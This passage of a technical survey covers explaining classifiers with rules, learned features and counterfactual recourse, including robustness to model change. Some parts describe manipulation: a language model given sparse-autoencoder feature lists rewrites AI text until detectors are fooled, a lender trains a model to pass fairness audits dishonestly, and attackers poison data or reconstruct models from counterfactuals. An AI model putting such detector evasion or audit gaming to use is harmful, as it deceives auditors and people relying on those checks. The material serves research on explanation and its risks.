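On three datasets and three types of classifier, anchors had an average precision of 93% to nearly 100% on new cases. LIME's linear explanations had an average precision of 66% to 81% when applied to every new case. The anchors' coverage ranged from 1% to 29%.

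Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people who had studied machine learning to predict classifiers' decisions, and to answer only when they were very confident. The table shows how they did after seeing one explanation. In the last two tasks, a model answered questions about an image.

| Task | Correct with LIME | Correct with an anchor | Answered with LIME | Answered with an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
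| Census income | 68% | 100% | 89% | 43% |
| Recidivism | 98% | 98% | 55% | 25% |
| First image | 58% | 93% | 72% | 32% |
| Second image | 76% | 99% | 54% | 27% |

The anchors made people more accurate partly by showing them when not to answer. On census income, people with an anchor correctly predicted 43% of all cases and made no mistakes, while people with LIME correctly predicted 61% but got another 28% wrong. Anchors are therefore the better choice when a wrong prediction does more harm than a missing one. The advantage disappeared after a second explanation on the same task, when 87% of answers were correct with anchors and 90% with LIME. On recidivism, anchors gained an advantage only after the second explanation (96% against 73%).

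Anchors are least useful near the decision boundary. When a classifier narrowly placed one person in the high-income group, the anchor needed nine of the twelve features, so hardly anyone else fits the rule. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) describes the same weakness. For applicants who narrowly miss a loan, a counterfactual will often be more useful than an anchor, since they need only a small change.

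The sampling is also slow for large models. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reduces the number of queries by storing an unfinished rule from each explanation, with a precision of about 80%, and reusing it. For a new input, it finds the most similar earlier input and adapts the stored rule, for instance by replacing "best", from one positive review, with "nice", from another. It then adds conditions until the rule is precise enough. With the language model Llama 3 8B as the classifier, the average time per explanation fell from 513 to 59 seconds. The rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions on average, and coverage fell from 10% to 9%. With a smaller language model, Gemma 2 2B, it was about three to five times as fast as Anchors, depending on the task. With other classifiers, such as random forests and an image classifier, it was only about twice as fast.

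### LORE: rules for both decisions

An anchor explains why the lender refused but not what would have led to approval. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, which explains both with a small decision tree fitted near the input.

LORE first creates about 1,000 neighbours, half with the same decision as the input and half with a different one. A genetic algorithm produces each half, starting from copies of the input and favouring, over ten generations, the candidates with the highest fitness:

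fitness = 1 if the candidate gets the wanted decision + (1 − distance from the input) − 1 if the candidate is identical to the input

Many of the resulting neighbours lie close to the boundary. LORE then fits a decision tree to the classifier's decisions on these neighbours. The input's path through the tree becomes the rule. Paths that lead to the other decision become counterfactual rules, and LORE keeps those with the fewest conditions that the input fails.

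Suppose the lender uses the small decision tree from earlier and LORE recovers it exactly. Our applicant's rule is "if debt is above $15,000 and income is at most $60,000, refuse". Two paths lead to approval:

- "If debt is above $15,000 and income is above $60,000, approve."
- "If debt is at most $15,000 and income is above $30,000, approve."

The applicant fails one condition on each path, so LORE returns both rules. It treats them as equally small changes, although the first requires over $20,000 more income and the second only $5,000 less debt.

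The tree is a surrogate, so its rules can misdescribe the classifier. Across three datasets and three types of classifier, the tree's decision matched the classifier's for 96% of the inputs to be explained. But when Guidotti and colleagues turned the counterfactual rules into specific inputs, the classifier's decision changed only 59% of the time. With simpler ways of generating neighbours, it changed 35% to 50% of the time. An applicant who relied on an untested LORE counterfactual would therefore have a considerable risk of being refused again.

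LORE's direct rules had higher coverage than anchors and similar precision on the generated neighbours, and they changed less when the random sampling was repeated. *ReasonX* (2026) also derived rules from a surrogate tree. It reported higher precision and coverage than Anchors and running times 10 to 100 times shorter, but Anchors produced shorter rules.

### From single decisions to a whole class

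Explanations of single decisions can also be combined into a description of an existing classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues choose a few anchors that together cover as many cases as possible. On the recidivism data, a random anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, but ten well-chosen ones covered about half.

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) starts from feature importances, such as LIME's coefficients, instead of rules. For each class, it finds groups of features that are often important together. For each group, it draws the smallest box in those features that contains the relevant cases, and splits the box with a decision tree if it contains too many cases from other classes. It then repeatedly chooses the box that covers the most cases not yet covered. This last step is a heuristic because finding the smallest set of boxes is NP-complete. Even deciding whether two boxes are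 enough to separate a class exactly is NP-complete.

They tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets, because networks with similar accuracy can reach the same decision for different reasons. They scored the rules with F1, which combines precision with the share of a class that the rules find. CFIRE did better on average than Anchors on 13 datasets when both used the same number of rules. With no limit on the number of rules, Anchors did better on eight datasets but used up to three times as many rules.

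CFIRE's boxes also have limits on every side. Anchors might produce the rule "income above $60,000" with no upper limit, while CFIRE would stop the rule at the highest income in its sample. This is more cautious, but it leaves unusual applicants without a rule, even when the classifier's decision about them is obvious.

### Explain the classifier or replace it?

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop Bayesian rule sets, argued in a 2019 paper that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. The strongest reason is that explanations of an opaque model can be inaccurate, a point Antony and colleagues also make and LORE's failed counterfactuals illustrate. When the rules are the classifier, they can't misdescribe it, and experts can inspect or correct them before it refuses anyone.

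This argument depends on how much accuracy the rules lose. Wang and colleagues note that many decisions have many good models, including very simple ones. The results for GRA support this for tabular data, and *SR4-Fit* (2026) claims that its newer rule learner produces compact, stable rules without losing performance.

Ribeiro and colleagues reply that interpretable rule systems are almost never suitable for text or images, which have too many features, and that elsewhere they may not be accurate enough. The ten-point losses on chess and Connect-4 show that this can happen with tabular data. Also, an applicant or outside auditor can't replace the lender's model, so they need an explanation of the one that made the decision. Yu and colleagues, whose method explains opaque models, say such explanations should complement interpretable models, not replace them where those are feasible.

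For a lender with a few dozen meaningful features, the evidence favours trying an interpretable model first and using an opaque one only if it is clearly more accurate. But the interpretable model doesn't have to be a set of rules. The loan formula, for example, has three terms and describes every decision exactly, while nineteen rules would still miss 5% of the approvals.

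## Why rules carry over poorly to other inputs

A rule explains other people's decisions only if it holds for them. Lécué and Wu complained in 2018 that explanations based on relaxing a boundary are still "handcrafted from features and raw data", often as rules that are hard to generalise. They were criticising a 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues, apparently the shorter version of the work on Bayesian rule sets. "Handcrafted" seems an unfair description of that method, since a program finds the rules, although people choose the features. Lécué and Wu don't explain why rules generalise badly. There are at least five reasons, and no single remedy deals with all of them.

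### How a good rule fails elsewhere

The simplest problem is low coverage. A rule that explains one decision well may apply to hardly anyone else, and counterfactuals have a similar weakness. Paying off $10,000 would get our applicant the loan, but if applications are spread evenly over the possible range, it would work for only 19% of the people the lender refuses. The others owe less than $10,000 or are too far from the boundary.

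Cut points also depend on the sample. Suppose the lender wants the highest income limit below which "refuse" is right 95% of the time. At a branch where debts are spread evenly up to $50,000, the limit is about $43,000. At a branch where nobody owes more than $25,000, it is about $36,700, although both branches use the same classifier. Our applicant, who earns $40,000, falls under the rule at the first branch but not at the second. The first branch's rule would be right only 90% of the time at the second.

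When features move together, the data can't show which of them a rule should use. If every applicant owes $10,000 plus a quarter of their income, the people who earn less than $64,000 are exactly the people who owe less than $26,000. If the lender refuses exactly these people, "if income is below $64,000, refuse" and "if debt is below $26,000, refuse" are both always right for these applicants, so a rule learner could pick either. On applications spread evenly over the whole range, the first rule is right 84% of the time and the second less than half the time.

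Features in images and text have no fixed meaning. Income means the same thing in every application, but the pixel at a given position may show an ear in one photo and grass in the next. A rule about the fifth word of a letter stops working if the writer adds a greeting. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, also note that single pixels or pieces of words may be too fine-grained to help people understand a model at a higher level.

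Finally, rules that explain different decisions can contradict each other. The anchor for our applicant, "if income is at most $50,000 and debt is above $12,500, refuse", has a precision of 99.3%. "If income is at least $41,800 and debt is at most $20,000, approve" has a precision of 95%. Both apply to someone with an income of $45,000 and a debt of $15,000, whom the lender refuses. Each rule meets a 95% precision threshold, but a reader who has both can't tell which one to believe. Some such difficulty is unavoidable because inputs with the same decision may share no values that could explain it, as in Amgoud and Cooper's impossibility result.

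### One explanation for a whole group

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) addresses low coverage by looking for a few changes that work for many people. Its method, AReS, produces two-level rules. The outer condition picks out a group, and the inner rule gives a current state and a change, as in "for applicants under 30: if debt is above $20,000, reduce it to at most $10,000". AReS starts with combinations of conditions that are common in the data. It then looks for a set of rules that covers many people, seldom fails, and requires only small changes to features that are easy to change. In the experiments, a set could have at most 20 rules and ten groups.

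To learn which features are easy to change, AReS uses comparisons between pairs of features. The probability that feature i is harder to change than feature j is

e^(cost of i) / (e^(cost of i) + e^(cost of j))

If three-quarters of experts think income is harder to change than debt, income's cost is 1.1 higher than debt's. Rawal and Lakkaraju had no experts for their experiments and simulated the comparisons at random, so the costs they report don't measure how hard features really are to change.

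On bail decisions, AReS's changes worked for about 97% of people or more. On German credit data, they worked for 78% with a neural network as the classifier and only 40% with a random forest. Rawal and Lakkaraju built and scored the rules on the same half of the data, so even the good results don't show that the rules carry over to new people. In a later benchmark on census incomes, AReS's validity was only 0.17. The formal guarantee is also weak. With three constraints, the search is guaranteed to reach only about 19% of the best possible score, so up to about 81% of people could still get a change that fails.

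When someone meets several rules, AReS avoids contradictions by applying the rule with the best record. This was rarely necessary, because at most 1.5% of people met more than one rule.

Each AReS rule prescribes the same change for everyone it covers. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) fixes only the direction of the change and lets its size vary from person to person. Suppose the direction for refused loan applicants is "earn more". With a fixed raise of $35,000, 55% of them would get the loan, and all of them would get it only with a fixed raise of $100,000. If each raise is only as large as that person needs, everyone gets the loan and the average raise is $35,000.

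GLOBE-CE draws random changes of equal size and keeps the direction that changes the decision for the most people. It then tries a range of step sizes along that direction for each person. Ley and colleagues prove that, for categories such as employment, a direction amounts to a list of if-then rules. The method gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the person's category and 0 for the others, adds the step, and chooses the category with the largest number.

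For example, if the columns are "unemployed", "part-time" and "full-time" and the direction is (0, 0.2, 0.7), an unemployed person starts at (1, 0, 0) and switches to full-time once the step size exceeds 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43. A part-time worker starts at (0, 1, 0) and switches once it exceeds 1 / (0.7 − 0.2), or 2. As the step size increases, the list therefore gains the rule "if unemployed, then full-time", followed by "if part-time, then full-time". On the German credit data, five rules of this kind changed the decision for 94% of refused applicants.

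The table shows the share of unfavourable decisions that each method changed when the classifier was a neural network.

| Dataset | AReS | GLOBE-CE, one direction | GLOBE-CE, three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 51% | 66% | 70% |
| German credit | 73% | 85% | 90% |
| Credit card default | 7% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Home equity credit | 5% | 93% | 95% |

GLOBE-CE took less than ten seconds each time, while AReS took between two minutes and almost three hours. AReS did worst on the last two datasets, whose many continuous features it must first cut into intervals. Its slow search explains part of the gap. A faster version that Ley and colleagues wrote changed 99.8% of the credit card decisions, but at more than three times GLOBE-CE's average cost.

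A summary can also mislead people about whom the classifier treats worse. Ley and colleagues built a model in which 90% of refused women needed only healthcare cover, while 90% of refused men needed both a job and property, which counted as twice as large a change. Seven of the eight people who saw GLOBE-CE's summary described this bias correctly. None of the eight who saw AReS's summary did, because it didn't show how many people each rule applied to. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's own study, 70% of AReS users described a racial bias correctly, while nobody who saw averages of individual counterfactuals did. But the biased model in that study was a set of two-level rules, which is the ideal case for AReS. When the model was a neural network, the figures were 56% and 11%.

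*GLANCE* (2024) keeps the changes fixed but offers several. With eight changes, its tree-based version altered between 80% and 100% of decisions across five datasets, depending on the dataset and on how it generated candidates. The average size of the changes (their "cost") varied more. On census incomes, all four ways of generating candidates changed the decision for over 99% of people, but the average cost ranged from 1.8 to 9.4, so high coverage alone doesn't make a summary good advice.

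Someone who receives a list of changes still has to know which one to use. *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024) introduces T-CREx, which adds this information. It fits trees to the classifier's outputs and finds boxes in which the classifier very probably gives the other decision. It then learns "metarules" that mark where each box is the best target, using a cost based on sparsity and feasibility. For the small loan tree from earlier, they would look roughly like this:

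- If debt is at most $15,000, earn more than $30,000.
- If debt is above $15,000 and income is at most $30,000, earn more than $60,000.
- If debt is above $15,000 and income is between $30,000 and $60,000, either earn more than $60,000 or cut debt to $15,000, whichever is more feasible.

The metarules don't overlap, so they can't contradict each other, though like LORE's rules they can misdescribe the classifier.

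*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) does something similar for explanations that consist of coefficients. Its program calculates an explanation at every corner of a box of inputs and splits the box if the explanations differ too much. For a heart disease classifier, cholesterol had 68% of the weight for patients aged 29 to 44 with high cholesterol, but 20% for patients aged 63 to 77 with lower cholesterol. A single set of coefficients would have been wrong for at least one of these groups. The method is practical only with few features, since a box has 8 corners with three features and more than a billion with thirty. It could also miss a change inside a box that doesn't affect the corners.

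### A better vocabulary

Group summaries reuse the classifier's features, so they can't help when those features are pixels. Lécué and Wu propose restating explanations using concepts from an ontology, a structured vocabulary that records facts such as "every wolf is an animal".

Their example uses the records of 306 people who had breast cancer surgery in Chicago between 1958 and 1970. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts whether a patient will survive for at least five years from their age, the year of the operation and the number of lymph nodes with cancer. It predicts survival for a 30-year-old who had an operation in 1964 and had one such node. The method explains this as follows:

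1. Find patients on the boundary. For this classifier, Lécué and Wu use the convex hull, the tightest envelope around the data, which has 42 patients on it. They choose up to eight from the predicted class, with well-spread ages.
2. Add patients from the same class who resemble the one in question. Then repeat both steps for the other class.
3. Translate each value into a concept. A 35-year-old who had an operation in 1963 and no nodes with cancer becomes "the Silent Generation" (born between 1925 and 1941), "operation in the 1960s" and "no positive node".
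4. Search the ontology for more general concepts that link several of these, favouring short lists and concepts with high weights.
5. Take the concept difference, which removes what the two classes share. Subtracting "PhD student" from "graduate student", for instance, leaves "master's student".

The concepts for survival were "operation in the 1960s", "no positive node" and "the Silent Generation". The other class also had the first two, so only "the Silent Generation" distinguished survival from the other class. The top-ranked contrast was with the G.I. Generation, who were born earlier.

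This short explanation probably carries over less well than the raw features would. Belonging to the Silent Generation stands in for being young, but the age cutoff is 33 for operations in 1958 and 45 for those in 1970. A 30-year-old patient today belongs to neither generation. The explanation also omits the number of nodes, which indicates how far the cancer has spread, because having none was common in both classes. The convex hull is the outer edge of the data, which can be far from where the classifier's decision changes. Lécué and Wu present this as an illustration, and they didn't test whether the concepts predict the classifier's decisions or whether people understand them better.

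In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs*, Dervakos, Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2022) measure how well such rules match a classifier. They describe a set of images in a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "image 7 contains a wolf" and "a wolf is a wild animal", and run the classifier on each image. A program then searches for descriptions that fit only images the classifier puts in one class. For example, "contains a wild animal" becomes a rule for the class "zoo" if the classifier puts every image with a wild animal in that class. Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues point out in *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* that such a rule can replace a long one that lists giraffes, zebras and every other species.

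These rules can also refer to an object without fixing its position. Dervakos and colleagues used images of simple shapes, where every image in one class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. An ordinary rule learner needs a table with separate columns for each object, and the cube may be the first object in one image and the sixth in another. With ten objects per image, the learner would need 90 separate rules to express "contains a large cube and a large cylinder".

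Four knowledge-graph rules agreed with a neural network on 85% of these images. One ordinary rule learner agreed with it on 77% using 20 rules, and another on 58% using 42. The knowledge graph's vocabulary made little difference on a table of mushroom data, where each column already has a fixed meaning. With 600 training examples, 13 knowledge-graph rules matched the classifier on 99.4% of new cases, and an ordinary learner did equally well with six.

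The choice of images also matters. Dervakos and colleagues tested whether the method could recover the true descriptions of all three classes of shapes. It did so with 600 images, and later with 43 when they included images from different classes with nearly identical descriptions. These images show which details separate the classes, much as samples near a decision boundary help a local surrogate.

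On real photos, the method produced the rule that a picture with a surfboard shows an aquatic animal. This seems to be a real bias of the classifier, probably because surfers and sea animals have the same background. Another rule identified wild animals by a nose, an ear and a plant, but it probably came from a flaw in the descriptions, which mentioned body parts for only some animals. The method guarantees that its rules are right about the images in the graph, in this case 100 photos that the researchers had checked by hand, but not about other photos.

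### Features learned from the classifier

An ontology helps only if someone has described the inputs in its terms. Another approach is to use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts in the numbers a neural network calculates internally. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct these numbers through a large middle layer in which only a few units can be active at once. Kerrigan and colleagues studied a news article classifier that represents each token with 768 numbers. Their autoencoder had 6,144 units, of which eight could be active for any token. Ideally, each unit responds to one concept wherever it occurs in the text. One of theirs responded to sports statistics.

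In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features contain the information a classifier needs by replacing its internal numbers with a reconstruction from 20 learned features. They trained the autoencoder that produces these features together with a small classifier that predicted the original decisions, so that the features would be relevant to the task. For each of seven language models, the decision on new texts stayed the same 96% to 98% of the time, averaged over four datasets. Each feature was active for about one text in ten, so a text had about two active features on average.

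These figures are good, but they don't show that people could predict the decisions, because the test uses the features' exact numerical values, not a description of what they mean. Independent component analysis, a much older method, preserved more decisions for six of the seven models, although its components were active for every text and had little clear meaning. In most cases the features also came from near the end of the network, by which point it has already done much of the classification. Removing one of the 20 features changed the decision for 10% to 18% of the texts in which it was active, so most decisions didn't depend on any single feature.

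Putting the features into words is harder. Kerrigan and colleagues asked five PhD students to explore the news classifier, and some found features they couldn't interpret. A feature might respond to a phrase in an article but not to the same phrase copied into a test box, because its response also depended on the surrounding text. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) studies rules that describe features in attention layers, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. Fairly simple rules approximated some features reasonably well, but no concise rule worked for others.

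The best evidence on new kinds of input comes from Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a language model to detect AI-generated text and extracted features from it with autoencoders. A second language model wrote a short description of each feature. To test each description, the second model used it to predict how strongly various texts would activate the feature. The researchers kept only features whose predicted and actual activations had a correlation of at least 0.7, then trained a linear classifier on these. They repeated the process with features from the language model before it was trained to detect AI text.

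The table shows F1 scores for finding AI texts. The two "new text" columns are for collections not used in training.

| Classifier | Familiar text | New text, first collection | New text, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Features from the detector | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Features from the original model, autoencoder adapted to the task | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
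| Features from the original model, standard autoencoder | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Grammar and style features | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

The detector's own features did almost as well as the detector on familiar text and just as badly on the first new collection. An explanation should fail where the detector fails, because a description that still worked there would not be describing the detector. Features from the original model carried over much better, but the classifier built on them is a new detector, so it doesn't explain the old one.

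Even readable features can be as narrow as raw data. In a second experiment, on academic peer reviews, one of the strongest signs of GPT-4o's writing was a double colon after a bold heading. It appeared in 54,293 AI reviews and 11 human ones. This rule works very well on these reviews, but it would probably fail as soon as the model's formatting changed. Descriptions of features can also be too broad. When Dugan and colleagues informally converted some descriptions into exact search patterns, about half matched almost exactly the text their feature responded to, and the rest also matched other text.

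The descriptions were still accurate enough to guide changes to a text. When Dugan and colleagues asked a language model to make AI-written documents sound more human, at most 8.7% of the detectors' decisions changed. When they gave it the list of active features and repeated the process three times, between 60% and 100% changed, with less than 40% of each text edited. The same list could help an auditor check how a detector makes its decisions or help a student get an AI-written essay past it.

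## What happens when people act on counterfactuals

A student who edits an AI-written essay until it passes a detector is acting on an explanation, and can check the result within seconds. Our refused loan applicant (income 4, debt 2), by contrast, may need years to pay off $10,000, and the lender may be using a different classifier by the time they reapply.

*A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) separates two questions about an applicant who was refused a loan: what profile would have led to the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile. A counterfactual gives only the profile, but recourse, a change that a person can make in the world to obtain a different decision, requires knowing the actions.

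### What a person can change

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) call a feature actionable if a person can change it. Age is immutable, while holding a PhD is conditionally immutable, because people can gain one but not lose it. Their method lists the allowed changes to each feature, then uses an integer program to find the easiest combination that would change a linear classifier's decision to an approval. If no combination works, the solver proves it. In their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second.

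Suppose the lender also subtracted 7 points for any past default. The best possible application, with an income of $100,000 and no debt, scores 6 without a default, so anyone who had ever defaulted would always be refused. A counterfactual search that ignored actionability might propose removing the past default, which the applicant cannot do.

A linear classifier offers recourse to everyone if it uses only actionable features and doesn't give everybody the same decision. But that recourse may require a drastic change, such as a raise from $50,000 to $1 million.

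Ustun and colleagues audited logistic regression models on the records of 30,000 credit card clients. They measured the difficulty of changing a decision by the largest shift that any one feature needed, in percentiles of the population. A stronger penalty on the number of features barely affected accuracy, but it left some people with no recourse and raised the median difficulty for the others from 20 to 39 percentiles. The people without recourse were held back by a feature that recorded whether they had *ever* defaulted. No explanation could give them a way out under that model, but replacing the feature with one for recent defaults would.

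### When one change causes another

Even a feasible change to one feature can affect others. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) therefore use a causal model to predict these effects, and search for the action that requires the least effort instead of the nearest input.

We can add one causal link to the loan example. Suppose people in the applicant's position use 40 cents of every extra dollar of income to pay off debt, so that debt = u − 0.4 × income, where u stands for everything else that affects a person's debt. The effect of a raise takes three steps to calculate:

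1. Use the applicant's present figures to find u. With income 4 and debt 2, it is 3.6.
2. Set income to its new value.
3. Recalculate debt with the same u.

Each extra unit of income now adds 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.28 points, so the applicant needs 1.2 / 1.28 = 0.9375 units, a raise of $9,375. Their debt then falls to $16,250 without any further decision. The raise is now a smaller action than the original recommendation to pay off $10,000, although it changes the application more ($13,125 in total). This comparison does not count the extra repayments as part of the action, which is reasonable only if the applicant would have made them anyway.

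The link could also run the other way. In the autoencoder example, debt rose by 25 cents for every extra dollar of income. If higher income *causes* that borrowing, an applicant who gets the recommended raise of $15,000 would score −0.45 and be refused again. They would need a raise of $24,000 instead, which leads to the application that REVISE suggested (income $64,000, debt $26,000). That counterfactual was misleading about the classifier, but it would be a good forecast of what a raise does to this applicant's finances. Paying off $10,000 of debt would again be the cheapest option.

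Karimi and colleagues tested their method on 50 people whom a classifier had marked as risky borrowers in German credit data. Actions taken straight from counterfactuals required 39% more effort on average than those their method recommended when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. One man could wait a year and borrow $800 less, instead of waiting six years. Part of this advantage is to be expected, because their method minimises effort under the same causal model that the comparison uses. If that model is wrong, the easier action may fail. They estimated its equations from the data, and acknowledge in their survey that observational data alone can't identify the causal structure.

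Actions also take time. In the thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026), the cost of recourse depends on how long a change takes to spread through the causal graph. Two actions of equal size can have very different costs if one takes effect next month and the other in five years.

### When the classifier changes first

Suppose the lender retrains its classifier and the weight on income falls from 0.8 to 0.78. An applicant who paid off exactly $10,000 now scores −0.08, so the lender refuses them again.

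*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues) lists several other ways for advice to fail. Models with similar accuracy can disagree about individual cases, so a counterfactual that gets the desired decision from one model may not get it from another. People also carry out advice imprecisely. A margin protects against small shortfalls, but if the decision boundary is irregular, even overshooting can fail. For example, an applicant told that £55,000 would be enough might be refused with £55,100.

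*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) presented ROAR as the first method to protect recourse against model changes. ROAR repeatedly finds the most harmful change to the classifier's coefficients within a fixed limit, then moves the counterfactual to withstand it. When *RecourseBench* (2026) tried to reproduce ROAR's results, 36 of 72 figures came within 15% of the originals. The validity figures mostly matched, but the cost figures often didn't.

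Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, offer a guarantee that covers equally accurate models. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the best one's. ElliCE approximates this set by an ellipsoid around the best model's weights, θ. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to an input x is

θ·x − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x)

where H describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from θ. The square root is large where equally good models disagree. ElliCE looks for the nearest input whose *lowest* score still reaches the threshold.

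Suppose the model would fit the loan data equally well if the income weight shifted by 0.05, the debt weight by 0.1 or the constant by 0.1, and these shifts don't interact. For an income of 4 and a debt of 1, the lowest score is 0 − √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about −0.24, so some equally good models would refuse the loan. For all of them to approve it, the applicant would have to pay off about $12,000 instead of $10,000, or raise income alone by $19,700 instead of $15,000.

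The guarantee covers only models inside the ellipsoid and, for neural networks, only changes to the last layer. Turbal and colleagues also tested ElliCE on other models, counting a counterfactual as robust only if it received the desired outcome from every model in a test group. On home equity credit data, all of ElliCE's counterfactuals were robust to small adversarial changes to a network's weights, while none from a rival method, T:Rex, were. But T:Rex's counterfactuals were only about half as far from the original inputs. After ordinary retraining, 83% of T:Rex's counterfactuals and 100% of ElliCE's were robust, and their distances were much closer to each other (3.12 and 3.53).

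Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran the broadest comparison. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network. Some versions had new training data, a new random starting point or a different architecture, and others had only slightly perturbed parameters. The table shows how often a request produced a counterfactual that was valid for the original network and remained valid for an altered one. Distance is the average change per feature, in median absolute deviations.

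| Method | What it is designed to withstand | Still valid, home equity | Distance | Still valid, breast cancer | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Nothing | 52.0% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| Nearest approved training example | Nothing | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% | 1.55 |
| ROAR | Limited changes to a local linear surrogate | 86.2% | 0.48 | 94.6% | 1.23 |
| APΔS | Small random changes to parameters | 93.8% | 0.36 | 53.1% | 0.69 |
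| BetaRCE | A sample of retrained networks | 97.7% | 0.92 | 97.0% | 1.86 |
| RNCE | Every small change to parameters | 99.2% | 0.95 | 98.5% | 1.57 |
| RobX | Retraining, by avoiding areas with unstable scores | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |

Across the four datasets, between 32% and 48% of the valid counterfactuals from Wachter's method failed. Yet even the most disruptive kind of change, retraining on a random resample of the data, altered only 4.9% of the networks' decisions on ordinary test cases. Counterfactuals are far more fragile than ordinary cases because the search is designed to place them near the decision boundary.

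A counterfactual guaranteed to survive one kind of model change may not survive another. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived small parameter changes, but only 11% survived retraining from a new starting point. RobX's counterfactuals were reliable throughout, but on the home equity data they were more than twice as far from the original inputs as those from Wachter's method. Greater robustness doesn't always require greater distance, since APΔS did much better than Wachter's method on the same data with smaller changes to the inputs. None of these tests covers a lender that changes its policy or starts using new features.

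A lender could also keep its advice valid without any of these methods by promising to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within a year. It would then risk granting loans that its newer classifier would refuse.

### Unequal and manipulated recourse

Two groups can have the same approval rate but need changes of very different sizes to be approved. Ustun and colleagues trained one classifier on lending data that left out everyone under 35 and another on the full data, and set both to approve 10% of people. To be approved by the first classifier, the median young adult had to shift some feature by at least 66 percentiles, compared with 14 for the second. In a separate test on German credit data, men and women with similar predicted risks needed changes of different sizes to be approved, although the classifier didn't use sex.

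*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fairness between individuals from fairness between groups. Similar people should get similar advice, so it would be unfair to tell one applicant to earn $10,000 more and a near-identical one to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. Groups should have comparable chances of success and numbers of options. The two aims can conflict, because equalising the average burden across groups may require giving different advice to similar people in different groups.

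An auditor might test for group fairness by comparing the average size of men's and women's counterfactuals. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed how a dishonest lender could pass this test and still favour one group. They trained a classifier together with a small change to the input, δ, to meet several goals at once:

- The classifier predicts the real outcomes accurately.
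- Counterfactuals for the two groups are equally far away on average.
- Adding δ to a favoured applicant's data leads the search to a much closer counterfactual.
- δ itself is small.

In the paper's illustration, δ changes a man's age by half a year. The auditor uses the true ages and sees equal treatment, while the lender adds δ before generating advice for men. On loan and crime data, this manipulation made the changes recommended to the favoured group 2 to 20 times smaller without reducing accuracy.

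The trick exploits searches that move downhill on a loss, including Wachter's method and DiCE. Training shapes the loss so that a search from the true input stops at a distant local minimum, while a search from a slightly altered input reaches a nearby one. A counterfactual requiring smaller changes was therefore available to everyone, even though the auditor's search did not find it.

Slack and colleagues found that adding noise to the starting point, searching over fewer features and using simpler models all help against this kind of manipulation. Exact search prevents it because it never stops at a distant local minimum. For linear models, ElliCE offers a related guarantee that moving an input by some distance moves its counterfactual by no more than that distance. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, whose complicated loss surfaces give the most opportunity for this kind of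 manipulation.

Someone outside the lender can interfere too. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) add misleading cases to the training data so that one person, a group or everyone must make larger changes to be accepted. The attacker takes people whom the classifier refuses, finds their counterfactuals, and adds these points to the data with the label "refused". Retraining then pushes the boundary away from those people. In the loan example, the attacker might plant records of borrowers with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $10,000 who defaulted. The attacker needs only predictions and counterfactuals, and can use the counterfactuals to choose where to place the false records. A better search for counterfactuals can't undo this, because the boundary itself has moved.

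### What counterfactuals reveal to outsiders

Lenders also have reason to worry about explanations, because counterfactuals can reveal where a classifier's decision boundary lies. The shortest path to a boundary meets it at a right angle, so each nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance reveals a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction there.

For the loan formula, one explanation is enough to work out the lender's entire decision boundary. The applicant moves from (4, 2) to about (4.46, 1.31), and the boundary is the line through the second point at right angles to this move, which is income = 2.5 + 1.5 × debt.

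Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, calculate how fast an outsider can learn a curved boundary. If the approved region is convex (it has no dents) and its boundary is smooth, each counterfactual supplies a flat surface that touches the region, and together these surfaces enclose it. With n random queries and d features, the share of inputs on which this copy disagrees with the original shrinks in proportion to

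n^(−2/(d − 1))

With two features, doubling the number of queries cuts the error to a quarter. With eleven features, halving the error takes 32 times as many queries. This rate holds for large numbers of queries, so a lender can't use it to work out how many explanations are safe to give.

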